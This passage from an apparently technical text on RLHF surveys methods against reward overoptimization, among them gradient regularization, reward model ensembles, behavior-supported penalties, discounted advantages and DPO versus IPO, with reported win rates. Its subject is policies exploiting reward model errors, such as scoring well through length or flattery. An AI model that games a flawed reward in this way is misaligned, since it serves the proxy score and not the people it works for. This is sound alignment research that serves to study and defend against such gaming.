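The gradient norm and the reward model's errors could fall together without one causing the other. *Gradient regularization* tests the connection more directly by penalising the norm. If *J*(φ) is the average proxy reward of a policy with parameters φ, training maximises

$$J(\phi) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert \nabla J(\phi) \rVert^2$$

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. This favours flat optima, where small changes to the parameters barely change the reward. The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, however sharp, but random differences between batches keep the policy moving around the top. Suppose the reward falls by ½*hx*² at a distance *x* from the peak, so the gradient there has size *hx*. At a distance of 0.1, the squared gradient is 100 for a sharp peak with *h* = 100, but only 0.01 for a flat one with *h* = 1.

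An exact update would require second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for a large network. Ackermann and colleagues instead calculate the gradient, move the parameters a tiny step along it, and calculate the gradient again on the same rollouts. The difference between the two gradients gives the correction. In one of their mathematics experiments, this lengthened each policy update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, while generating the rollouts took 7.4 seconds.

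Their argument that flat optima make the reward model more accurate has three steps:

1. Penalising the gradient norm steers training towards flat optima.
2. At a flat optimum, the policy rarely produces two similar responses with very different scores. A small change in the parameters changes the responses slightly, so if the average score hardly moves, neighbouring responses can't have very different scores.
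3. When two similar responses do have very different scores, the reward model is probably wrong about at least one of them, because true quality should not change abruptly between near-identical responses.

Ackermann and colleagues put a number on the last step. Call a pair of responses *sharp* if they are at most a distance δ apart but their scores differ by more than *K*. Suppose true quality changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, and that *K* is greater than *L*δ. If a share *P* of the policy's response pairs are sharp, the reward model's average loss exceeds that of a perfect reward model by at least

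$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2 P$$

With *K* = 2 and *L*δ = 0.5, the reward model gives the higher-scored response in every sharp pair at least an 88% probability of being preferred, while the true probability is at most 62%. If a tenth of all pairs are sharp, the extra loss is at least 0.013. This is small compared with the 0.693 loss from random guessing, so the guaranteed benefit of removing every sharp pair is small, though the real benefit could be larger.

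The second step assumes that the policy draws its responses from a normal distribution in a continuous space and that the reward model's scores change smoothly across that space. Language models choose discrete tokens, so neither assumption is literally true of them. The argument also requires a measure of distance between responses. Ackermann and colleagues suggest similarity in meaning but accept that this fits reasoning tasks less well, since changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

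Even if all the assumptions held, flatness would not guarantee accuracy. Ackermann and colleagues warn that a reward model could have flat optima that are wrong. Gradient regularization might then cause overoptimization, and a low gradient norm would wrongly suggest that the reward was accurate. They did not observe this, but the earlier example of answer length shows how it could happen. If each extra word adds slightly to the score, two answers of similar length always receive similar scores, so no pair is sharp even though an 800-word answer scores far too high.

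Ackermann and colleagues then tested the method on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the labels and compared the policies' answers with reference answers. The team tuned each method separately and kept the checkpoint with the best win rate during training.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
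| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularization did best at every model size, without any KL penalty. Resets did slightly worse than the ordinary KL penalty at 1.5 billion parameters and clearly worse at 3 billion, so their success on summaries doesn't carry over to every task.

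These results are also evidence that a KL penalty does more than early stopping. If the two were equivalent, the best checkpoint of an unrestrained run should be as good as the best checkpoint of a penalised one, but the penalised policy was better at all three sizes, by 8.6 percentage points at the largest. Gao and colleagues found the two equivalent in 2022, although they used different models and a different algorithm.

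For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the team repeated the process three times, each time with a new supervised model and reward model. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty by 3.2, 1.6 and 1.7 points. Resets did best in the run with the most accurate reward model, winning 42.4% of comparisons, against 40.2% for gradient regularization. The win rate with a KL penalty ranged from 25.1% to 38.5% across the repetitions, so the quality of the starting models mattered much more than the choice of restraint.

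Another result supports the link between flatness and accuracy. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on TL;DR with strong gradient regularization, the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses fell below its value at the start of training. The reward model had not changed, so the policy must have moved to responses that the reward model scored more accurately. They did not see this drop with a KL penalty or resets.

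Gradient regularization also helped when another language model provided the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on school mathematics problems, with a judge model of the same size. Without restraint, the policy's true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. It reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularization. None of the policies in these experiments had more than 3 billion parameters, so the evidence for resets and gradient regularization comes only from small models.

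### Ensembles of reward models

Besides monitoring disagreement among several reward models, a developer can build it into the reward, so that the policy gains less from disputed responses. With *k* reward models, two common rules are

$$r_{\mathrm{worst}} = \min_j r_j, \qquad r_{\mathrm{var}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(r_j - \bar r)^2$$

Worst-case scoring uses the lowest of the *k* scores. Variance-penalised scoring uses their average, *r̄*, minus λ times their variance. The table applies both rules to invented scores from three reward models, with λ = 0.1.

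| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.00 |
| Bad, one model wrong | 5.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.88 |
| Excellent but unusual | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.73 |
| Bad, all models wrong | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.00 |

Averaging alone is not enough when one model is badly wrong, because the bad response still scores higher than the good one, 1.5 to 1.0. Both cautious rules rank the good response higher. But with λ = 0.05, the bad response would score 1.19 and rank first again, so the developer has to choose λ well.

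Cautious scoring can also penalise excellent responses. Worst-case scoring ranks the excellent but unusual response below the merely good one because one model scores it too low. The variance penalty still ranks it higher at λ = 0.1, but at λ = 0.5 it scores 0.67 against the good response's 0.99. When all three models make the same mistake, neither rule helps, because there is no disagreement to penalise.

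In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested both rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a gold reward model, as Gao and colleagues had, and found that ensembles reduced overoptimization. Later that year, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce overoptimization but do not eliminate it, because all the members can reward the same misleading feature, such as length.

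Newer comparisons are less favourable to ensembles. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) tried an ensemble of three reward models, with a penalty proportional to the standard deviation of their scores. On TL;DR with Pythia 1B, the resulting policy won only 6.1% of comparisons with human-written summaries, compared with 21.0% for GRPO with a single reward model and 15.7% for the supervised model without reinforcement learning. The ensemble's members were smaller than the single reward model, but an ensemble with members of the same size won only 5.9%.

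The ensemble also did worse than the single reward model with three other policies on TL;DR. It did better on AlpacaFarm, where a policy based on Qwen 2.5 1.5B won 38.3% of comparisons when trained with the ensemble and 26.9% when trained with the single reward model. But the supervised model had started at 37.8%, so the ensemble mostly kept the policy from getting worse and improved it little. Most of the ensemble results come from a single run, and another choice of penalty might have worked better. The results still show that disagreement among a few models can be a poor guide to their errors. An ensemble also multiplies the computation needed to train and run the reward model, though it requires no extra labels.

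### Avoiding text unlike the reward model's data

A developer can also penalise unfamiliar text directly, without relying on disagreement. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) call a token *supported* if they estimate that it could plausibly have come next in the responses that people compared. A response with even one unsupported token counts as outside the reward model's data.

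Dai and colleagues build a reward model that keeps the language model's next-token output alongside the score. They train the score on the labels and the next-token output on the text of the labelled responses, so the model also estimates how likely each token is in the data. On held-out comparisons, the model scored responses about as accurately as a standard reward model.

Dai and colleagues apply the penalty through PPO's running estimate of the expected reward. After an unsupported token, they set the target for this estimate to the lowest possible value. Suppose a sentence could continue with a familiar word that leads to a score of 1, or with an unsupported string of symbols that leads to a score of 5. Ordinary PPO would make the symbols more likely. If the lowest possible value is −10, the new rule assigns −10 to the symbols and leaves the familiar word at 1, so the policy learns to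 avoid the symbols. By contrast, a KL penalty also discourages the policy from making familiar good responses much more common.

In the paper's definition, a token is unsupported if its probability in the data is zero. A language model never gives a token exactly zero probability, so an implementation needs a cut-off. When Ono and colleagues re-implemented the method, they tried cut-offs from one in ten thousand to one in a million.

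Dai and colleagues checked whether the proxy is more accurate on supported responses. They paired responses from RLHF training with the initial model's responses to the same prompts and compared the proxy's preferences with the gold model's. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs of supported responses, but on only 58.1% of pairs of unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. Unsupported responses became more common as training continued, which fits the account above of extremal Goodhart.

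They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against proxies of 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters, fitted to 30,000 labels from an 8-billion-parameter gold model. Under the new method, the gold reward kept rising for all three proxies and ended higher than under any alternative. Most of the alternatives, which included a KL penalty and ensembles of four reward models, still overoptimized. Policies trained with the new method also did not decline at KL distances where policies trained with a KL penalty were already getting worse.

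The paper proves that, under ideal conditions, training converges to the policy with the highest proxy reward among those that use only supported tokens. The proof doesn't guarantee true quality, and the reward model was still wrong about a quarter of the supported pairs. In the three-response example, the overrated bad answer might consist entirely of ordinary words in a familiar order. All its tokens would then be supported, and the policy would still receive 5 points for it.

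Ono and colleagues got mixed results when they tested the method on TL;DR. With Qwen 2.5 1.5B it did best of all the methods they tested, winning 78.3% of comparisons against 66.9% for GRPO. With Pythia 1B it raised the win rate from 21.0% to 40.4%. But it did worse than GRPO with the two larger policies, at 50.0% against 63.6% for Pythia 2.8B and 63.1% against 89.9% for Qwen 2.5 3B. The results for the larger policies come from single runs, and the team wrote its own implementation because it found no public code. Even so, the results cast doubt on whether the method works reliably outside its original experiments.

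### Discounting fragile advantages

Ono and colleagues ran these comparisons to test their own method, which works with a single, unchanged reward model. They use a variant of GRPO in which a response's *advantage* is its score minus its group's average. If the reward model gets the sign of the advantage wrong, training reinforces a response that it should suppress, or the reverse. Ono and colleagues therefore measure how small a change to the reward model would flip the sign.

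A typical reward model converts a response into a list of numbers, *h*, and computes the score as a weighted sum of them. Changing the weights by an amount of size *v* can change the advantage *A* of response *j* by at most *v* times the distance between *h*ⱼ and the group's average, *h̄*. The smallest change that can flip the sign is therefore

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}$$

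Training then replaces each advantage with

$$\tilde A_j = A_j\Big(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta_j}\Big)$$

Ono and colleagues choose ε so that a set share of the responses in each batch, between 10% and 50% in their tests, have Δ below it. Suppose two responses have an advantage of 0.5, but one is at a distance of 1 from the group's average and the other at a distance of 5. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the adjusted advantages are 0.3 and −0.5, so training reinforces the typical response less strongly and suppresses the unusual one. Suppressing the unusual response is useful if it earned its score through an error, but harmful if it really was better.

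The formula considers changes only to the reward model's final weights. To test this simplification, the team added random noise to all of the reward model's parameters. Responses with a higher Δ kept the sign of their advantage more often, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

The next table shows the share of comparisons with reference responses that each policy won at the end of training, averaged over three runs.

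| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | GRPO with adjusted advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

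Most of the 39-point gain for Pythia 1B arose because the GRPO policy got much worse later in the run. GRPO's best checkpoint won 55.8% of comparisons, while the best checkpoint with adjusted advantages won 62.1%. The method therefore gained about 6 points over GRPO with perfectly timed early stopping.

The larger benefit of adjusting the advantages may be that it matters less when training stops. The policy with adjusted advantages lost only about 2 points between its best checkpoint and the end of training, while the GRPO policy lost about 35. Finding the best checkpoint can take thousands of labels, so a policy that stays near its peak reduces the number needed. However, Ono and colleagues used the gold model's win rates to choose the settings for every method, and a team without a gold model would need labels for that choice. The method still needs a KL penalty, since the gold reward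 collapsed when β was as low as 0.001.

The benefit for Pythia 1B was largest with the fewest labels, about 116,000, and shrank with more. Large gains have so far come only from small models, and in a single run with a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, the method raised the win rate from 87.3% to 89.0%.

Three members of the team also worked on the gradient regularization paper, so the two papers are not independent. Their results for Pythia 1B are not directly comparable. Ordinary GRPO won 62.2% of comparisons in the paper on resets and 21.0% in the paper on adjusted advantages, which used fewer than half as many labels and different training settings. The 78.1% win rate with resets therefore doesn't show that resets work better than adjusted advantages.

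### Reward models with few features

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to make the reward model itself less likely to learn misleading features. Their reward model computes a score by adding up features that can't be negative:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k \theta_k\,\Phi_k, \qquad \theta_k \ge 0,\; \Phi_k \ge 0$$

Here θ*ₖ* measures how strongly feature *k* is present in a response, and Φ*ₖ* is the feature's weight, which is the same for all responses. The model represents both as probability distributions instead of single numbers, to allow for uncertainty. Training rewards accurate predictions of people's choices and penalises distributions that differ from a prior favouring values near zero. A feature therefore keeps a substantial weight only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

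Suppose a short correct answer scores 2 for correctness and 1 for length, while a long wrong answer scores 0 and 4. If both features have a weight of 1, the wrong answer wins 4 to 3. If training reduces the weight of length to 0.1, the correct answer wins 2.1 to 0.4. Real features have no names because the model learns them from the data. If length predicts most of the labels, it can keep a high weight, so this design can't correct a bias that labelers consistently share.

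On held-out comparisons, the design made much better use of labels. The table shows the accuracy of reward models built on Gemma 2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model.

| Reward model | 40,000 labels | 400,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.8% | 72.1% |
| Ensemble | 69.9% | 72.8% |
| InfoRM | 71.6% | 76.2% |
| Bayesian non-negative | 74.2% | 77.0% |

The new reward model was more accurate with 40,000 labels than the standard one with 400,000. The same was true for a newer base model of similar size, though by a smaller margin. The new design also reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.49 to 0.12 on a test where the worse responses were deliberately longer and better formatted. Accuracy improved much less for a strong 8-billion-parameter reward model, from 93.1% to 93.6% on a standard benchmark.

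The more important test is how well the reward model withstands optimisation. Under best-of-n sampling, Duan and colleagues saw overoptimisation with the standard reward model but not with the new one. They also used PPO to train two 8-billion-parameter policies against their 8-billion-parameter reward model and measured accuracy on eight benchmarks. The paper reports average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over the original models, but its individual benchmark scores imply gains of only 7.5 and 0.2.

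Even the gain of 7.5 points comes almost entirely from two benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 33% to 72% on a trivia test and from 67% to 83% on a reading test. Training on preferences for 20,000 prompts is unlikely to have more than doubled the model's factual knowledge. A more plausible explanation is that the policy changed how it presents its answers.

Human ratings provide better evidence that the policy improved. Two experts compared 50 pairs of responses without knowing which model had written them. On average, they preferred the trained policy in 51% of cases and the original model in 31%, and called the rest ties. But the comparison did not include a policy trained against a standard reward model, so the improvement could come from RLHF in general rather than the new design.

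## Reusing the same samples, and training directly on preference pairs

A team with a fixed set of labels can try to get more out of them by reusing data. It can make several passes over the labels when fitting the reward model, but this risks overfitting to individual labels. It can take several gradient steps on each batch of rollouts, which saves computation but trains the policy on responses it might no longer generate. It can also skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the labelled pairs. This removes the need for rollouts, but the policy then gets no feedback on its own responses.

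### Several passes over the labels

Developers usually stop fitting a reward model after about one pass through the data, because it then starts to overfit. In the earlier example from Zhu and colleagues, the first response is compared with the second a thousand times but with the third only once, so a single unlucky label can make the model score the third response far above the others.

Zhu and colleagues show why a short fit avoids this. If all scores start equal, one gradient step changes each score in proportion to the response's wins minus its losses. In the example, the first response should win about 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with the second. Even if it loses to the third, its net count is 461, compared with 1 for the third response and −462 for the second, so the unlucky label barely matters. But a single step can leave the scores far from their true values, which wastes information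 from the thousand comparisons between the first two responses.

Their method, *iterative data smoothing*, allows more passes by changing the labels along the way. Let *y* be the label for a comparison of responses *a* and *b*, with *y* = 1 if the judge chose *a* and 0 if the judge chose *b*. After each update of the reward model *r*, the method moves the label towards the model's own prediction:

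$$y_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,y_t + \eta\,\sigma\big(r_{t+1}(a) - r_{t+1}(b)\big)$$

The next update treats the fractional label as the probability that a judge prefers *a*. The coefficient η (β in the original paper) sets how fast the labels change.

Suppose η = 0.7 and the model still predicts 50% for the pair with one label. That label falls from 1 to 0.65, then 0.55, then 0.51, and soon has almost no effect on the scores. For the pair with a thousand labels, the model quickly learns to predict about 73%. The individual labels then move towards 73%, which is already their average, so the prediction stays accurate.

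Real datasets rarely contain many labels for the same two responses. The method therefore relies on the model learning faster about responses that resemble many others in the data. It also discounts rare labels even when they are right, giving up some information to avoid large errors.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on prompts from the helpfulness and harmlessness data of Bai and colleagues, with a 6-billion-parameter reward model supplying the labels. They fitted reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. With the standard loss, the models began to overfit after one or two passes. With smoothing, the held-out loss fell and then levelled off. The team then used PPO to train a policy against the best version of each reward model. The gold reward fell within a few thousand steps under the standard model but kept rising under the smoothed one.

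This result is better than early stopping alone would give, since the standard reward models were also taken from their best point in training. But the policy had only 125 million parameters, and the simulated labels followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Zhu and colleagues treat the problem as random variation in the labels, though they accept that bias may contribute. Smoothing wouldn't correct a bias that appears in most of the labels, because the model would learn to predict it.

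### Several gradient steps on the same rollouts

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), generating rollouts takes 60% of the computation in PPO and GRPO, and PPO usually makes four passes over each batch to get more out of it. After the first gradient step, though, the policy that generated the rollouts is slightly older than the one being trained.

Importance ratios correct for the difference. For each token, the ratio compares its probability under the current policy with its probability under the policy that wrote it:

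$$w_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The same idea works for whole responses. Suppose the old policy gave a plain response half the time and a flattering one the other half, and the reward model scores them 1 and 5. The current policy gives the flattering one 80% of the time, so the ratios are 0.4 for the plain response and 1.6 for the flattering one. The weighted average over the old rollouts is 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.6 × 5 = 4.2, which equals the current policy's average score.

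The correction becomes unreliable when the policies differ a lot. If a response had a probability of 0.1% and now has 50%, its ratio is 500. A batch of 100 old rollouts probably doesn't contain it, and if it does, that rollout outweighs all the others. PPO limits the damage by maximising

$$\min\big(w_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(w_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where *A* is the token's advantage, meaning how much better the result was than expected. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage and an original probability of 0.20 stops contributing to the gradient once its probability passes 0.24. With a negative advantage, it stops below 0.16. Clipping therefore limits how much the policy can learn from one batch, however many passes it makes.

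Taking extra steps on the same samples doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. It leaves the reward model unchanged and only helps the policy reach a high proxy reward with fewer rollouts. The policy can also find any exploitable errors in the reward model with fewer rollouts.

### How old rollouts can be

Reuse also allows *asynchronous training*, in which some processors generate rollouts while others update the policy. No processor has to wait, but the updates always use rollouts from an earlier policy. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of using older rollouts on the Reddit summarisation task, with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold reward model. They generated *N* small batches at a time, then made one update on each before generating more. With *N* = 1, every update used fresh rollouts. With *N* = 64, the policy generated new rollouts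 only four times in 256 updates.

PPO did best with *N* = 1, about as well with *N* = 2, and progressively worse as *N* increased further. But the relationship between the gold win rate and drift from the starting policy was roughly the same for every *N*. In this experiment, older rollouts slowed the policy's progress, and so increased the computation it needed, more than they worsened overoptimization at a given amount of drift.

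*Online DPO* samples two responses from the policy, uses the reward model to pick the better one, and trains on the pair with the loss derived below. It kept much more of its performance than PPO as *N* grew, and was the only method that still learned reasonably well at *N* = 64. Performance dropped more with fine-tuning on only the better of two responses, so online DPO's advantage may come from contrasting the two. Old rollouts also hurt performance less when the policy was larger, but the size of the reward model made no difference to this effect.

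Noukhovitch and colleagues found that asynchronous training, using rollouts one update old, reached the same win rate and drift as ordinary training and took 25% less time for a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot about 40% faster, with equal quality as judged by GPT-4.

They then tried two or three updates on each batch. For the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter policies, this raised the win rate at a given number of rollouts. However, they conclude that extracting further computation in such ways lowers performance. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) says that, in their results, older data led to a lower win rate or greater drift from the reference policy.

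In 2024, Noukhovitch and colleagues knew of no published RLHF work that trained asynchronously. *Humanline* (2025) called the practice typical, especially in large systems. Standard losses still seem to need fairly fresh rollouts. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) reports stable training when the processors that generate rollouts receive the new policy every one to four updates. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* used a loss designed for older data and trained summarisation policies about five times faster than asynchronous DPO.

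Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, trace the instability to the importance ratios. A useful measure is the effective sample size, which is commonly calculated as

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 100 rollouts all have a ratio of 1, the effective sample size is 100. If 99 have a ratio of 0.5 and one has a ratio of 500, the effective sample size is only 1.2, so the update depends almost entirely on that one response. The method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls. It kept training stable on mathematics and general reasoning with rollouts up to 128 steps old.

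Other work on reasoning tasks reports similar gains. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) found that a simple method that reuses earlier samples equals or beats GRPO on competition mathematics and programming, with far fewer samples. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* reuses old rollouts stored in a buffer, which cut computation sharply without reducing accuracy. These results suggest that training can now use much older rollouts than it could in 2024. But these tasks have checkable answers and no fitted reward model, so the results don't show that a policy can safely train for longer on the same human labels.

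### Direct preference optimization

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method of the same name (DPO) that needs neither a reward model nor rollouts. Its derivation starts from the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(*r*/β) and divides by a constant *Z*. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

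So any policy is the optimal policy for some reward, and we can read that reward off its probabilities. *Z* depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Write *m* for what remains, apart from the factor β:

$$m = \log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}$$

The margin *m* measures how much training has raised the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one. Replacing the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry loss with β*m* gives the DPO loss:

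$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta m)$$

Training on this loss is ordinary supervised learning on a fixed set of pairs. The method spread quickly because it is simpler and takes less computation than PPO. Lambert's 2026 textbook still covers such methods among the core stages of training.

On a finite set of labels, β may not restrain the policy as it does in RLHF, although the derivation suggests that it does. Suppose people compare two responses once, and the reference policy gives each response with probability one half. The table shows the loss as the policy shifts towards the chosen response, next to the loss of an alternative method, IPO.

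| Probability of chosen response | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.62 | 0.669 | 0.478 | 0.203 | 0.000 |
| 0.9 | 0.589 | 0.105 | 0.079 | 2.88 |
| 0.99 | 0.490 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 16.8 |
| 0.999999 | 0.224 | 0.000001 | 0.777 | 177 |

The DPO loss keeps falling at both values of β. It is lowest when the policy never gives the rejected response, which makes the margin infinite. β affects how quickly training approaches that point, but not where it is. The minimum is at a finite margin only if labels on the same pair disagree, and most pairs have just one label.

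A reward model fitted to one label has the same flaw, but RLHF fits the reward model before optimising the policy, so the developer can stop fitting while the score difference is still finite. If the developer stops at a difference of 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the chosen response by e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The KL penalty works because the reward is finite. DPO fits the reward and optimises the policy in the same step, so it reaches a finite margin only if training stops early.

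Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, made this argument in 2023 and proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) as a remedy. In the form that *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \Big(\beta m - \frac{1}{2}\Big)^2$$

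The loss is zero at *m* = 1/(2β) and rises on both sides. At β = 0.1, the target margin is 5, which gives the chosen response in the example a probability of 99.3%. At β = 1, the target is 0.5 and the probability is 62%. β thus limits the policy again, even with a single label. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed on small artificial problems that DPO can overfit where IPO does not. Some later papers set the target at 1/β instead, which doubles the margin for the same β.

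### Overoptimization without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether these methods overoptimize in practice. They compared DPO and IPO with SLiC, whose loss is max(0, 1 − β*m*), so a pair stops affecting training once its margin reaches 1/β. They trained Pythia policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation labels, using seven values of β for each. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset.

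With all three methods, the win rate again rose and then declined as β fell and the policies moved further from the reference. In the runs that allowed the most drift, the 6.9-billion-parameter policies usually did best after 25% of the first pass, then got worse as the KL distance kept growing. A larger β might have made better use of the remaining labels. Further passes can make the decline much worse, as they did in the earlier comparison of KL and chi-squared penalties.

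The 1-billion-parameter policy drifted furthest and started to overoptimize almost immediately. IPO was less prone to overoptimization than DPO or SLiC, and the largest IPO policy showed little or no decline, which supports the argument for a finite target. But IPO also kept the policies closer to the reference at the same β, so some of its advantage may come from stronger regularization. SLiC did about as badly as DPO even though its loss stops rewarding a larger margin once the margin is large enough, so an unlimited margin can't fully explain the overoptimization.

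A deeper problem is that these losses depend only on the two responses in each pair. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and people have compared only the first two. A policy with probabilities of 0.90, 0.10 and 0 has the same margin as one with 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90, because both make the first response nine times as likely as the second. DPO, IPO and SLiC therefore assign them the same loss, although the second policy, 90% of the time, gives a response that nobody has judged.

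Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, infinitely many policies minimise the loss while assigning probability to responses outside the data. They also trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences in an artificial task. Under all three losses they tested, substantial probability moved to sequences outside the training data, and both the preferred and rejected sequences became less likely. PPO would at least sample and score such responses, although the scores might be wrong.

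However, a drop in the probability of the chosen responses is not a reliable warning sign. The reference policy has usually been trained on those responses already, so almost any change from it makes them less likely. In the summarisation runs, the win rate first improved as the probability of the chosen responses fell, and declined only later.

The training loss and the policy's accuracy at ranking labelled pairs don't show when to stop either, since neither had a clear relationship with win rate among policies of the same size. Correcting for response length changed the results but didn't prevent overoptimization. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to PPO runs, *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), also fitted these win rates well. A quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well, so the evidence supports the general shape more than this exact formula.

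### Fixed pairs or the policy's own responses

DPO and PPO differ in their losses as well as their data, so comparing the two doesn't show whether rollouts matter. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used the IPO loss throughout and changed only the source of the pairs. *Offline* training used a fixed dataset, while *online* training sampled both responses from the current policy and used a proxy preference model to choose the better one.

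The comparison used four datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and chat. An 11-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels and measured the final quality, while the policies and proxies had 770 million parameters each. The proxy learned from the same labels as the offline policy, so online training used no extra information about the gold model's preferences.

Both kinds of training overoptimized, but online training generally had a higher win rate at the same KL distance, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. The gap was largest for summarisation and helpfulness. Tang and colleagues searched over learning rates, values of β and training lengths for the offline runs but used one fixed setting for the online runs, so tuning is unlikely to explain the online advantage. This means that offline training left some of the information in the labels unused,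 and that extra computation could recover it.

Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations:

- **Coverage.** They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained an offline policy on them. This barely helped except on the chat data, so seeing more varied responses isn't enough. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which fits the finding that slightly old rollouts are nearly as good as fresh ones.
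- **Quality.** Pairs written by a strong, fully trained online policy produced an offline policy only slightly better than the starting one. Pairs worked better when at least one response came from the starting policy.
- **Accuracy.** The proxy judged new responses more accurately than the policies did when their probabilities served as scores. But policies that ranked pairs more accurately did not write better responses. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the labelled pairs correctly, while the better-performing online policies were at or below chance.
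- **Size.** Policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap only slowly.

The gap also remained on most datasets when the loss only imitated the better response in each pair, though in that case shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. The most important factor seems to be training the policy on responses it is currently likely to give. If the policy has started to favour a bad response, online training samples that response and can make it less likely again. Training on a fixed dataset can't do this unless the dataset happens to contain something similar.

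This seems to conflict with the finding by Noukhovitch and colleagues that old rollouts leave PPO's curve unchanged. But even their oldest rollouts came from the same run, and the policy replaced them four times, whereas offline training never replaces its data. The two studies also used different losses. Both results are from 2024 and rely on noise-free labels from a gold model, so the gap may be larger or smaller with current models and human judges.

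Later practice often falls between the two. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that fully online training needs frequent judgements during the run, which can raise computing and labelling costs considerably. It instead generates a batch of pairs from the policy before DPO training starts or resumes, and can mix them with existing data. If a reward model judges the new pairs, the batch requires only computation, but the policy can still exploit that model's errors. If people judge them, the team must pay for new labels.

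## How often to collect fresh labels

Training a policy on its own recent responses works better than training it on a fixed dataset, but someone has to judge those responses. If people judge them, a team with a limited budget must choose a refresh interval, which is the amount of policy training between label collections. The team can measure this interval in gradient steps, but KL distance from the policy whose responses people last judged is more informative.

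### Refreshing too early or too late

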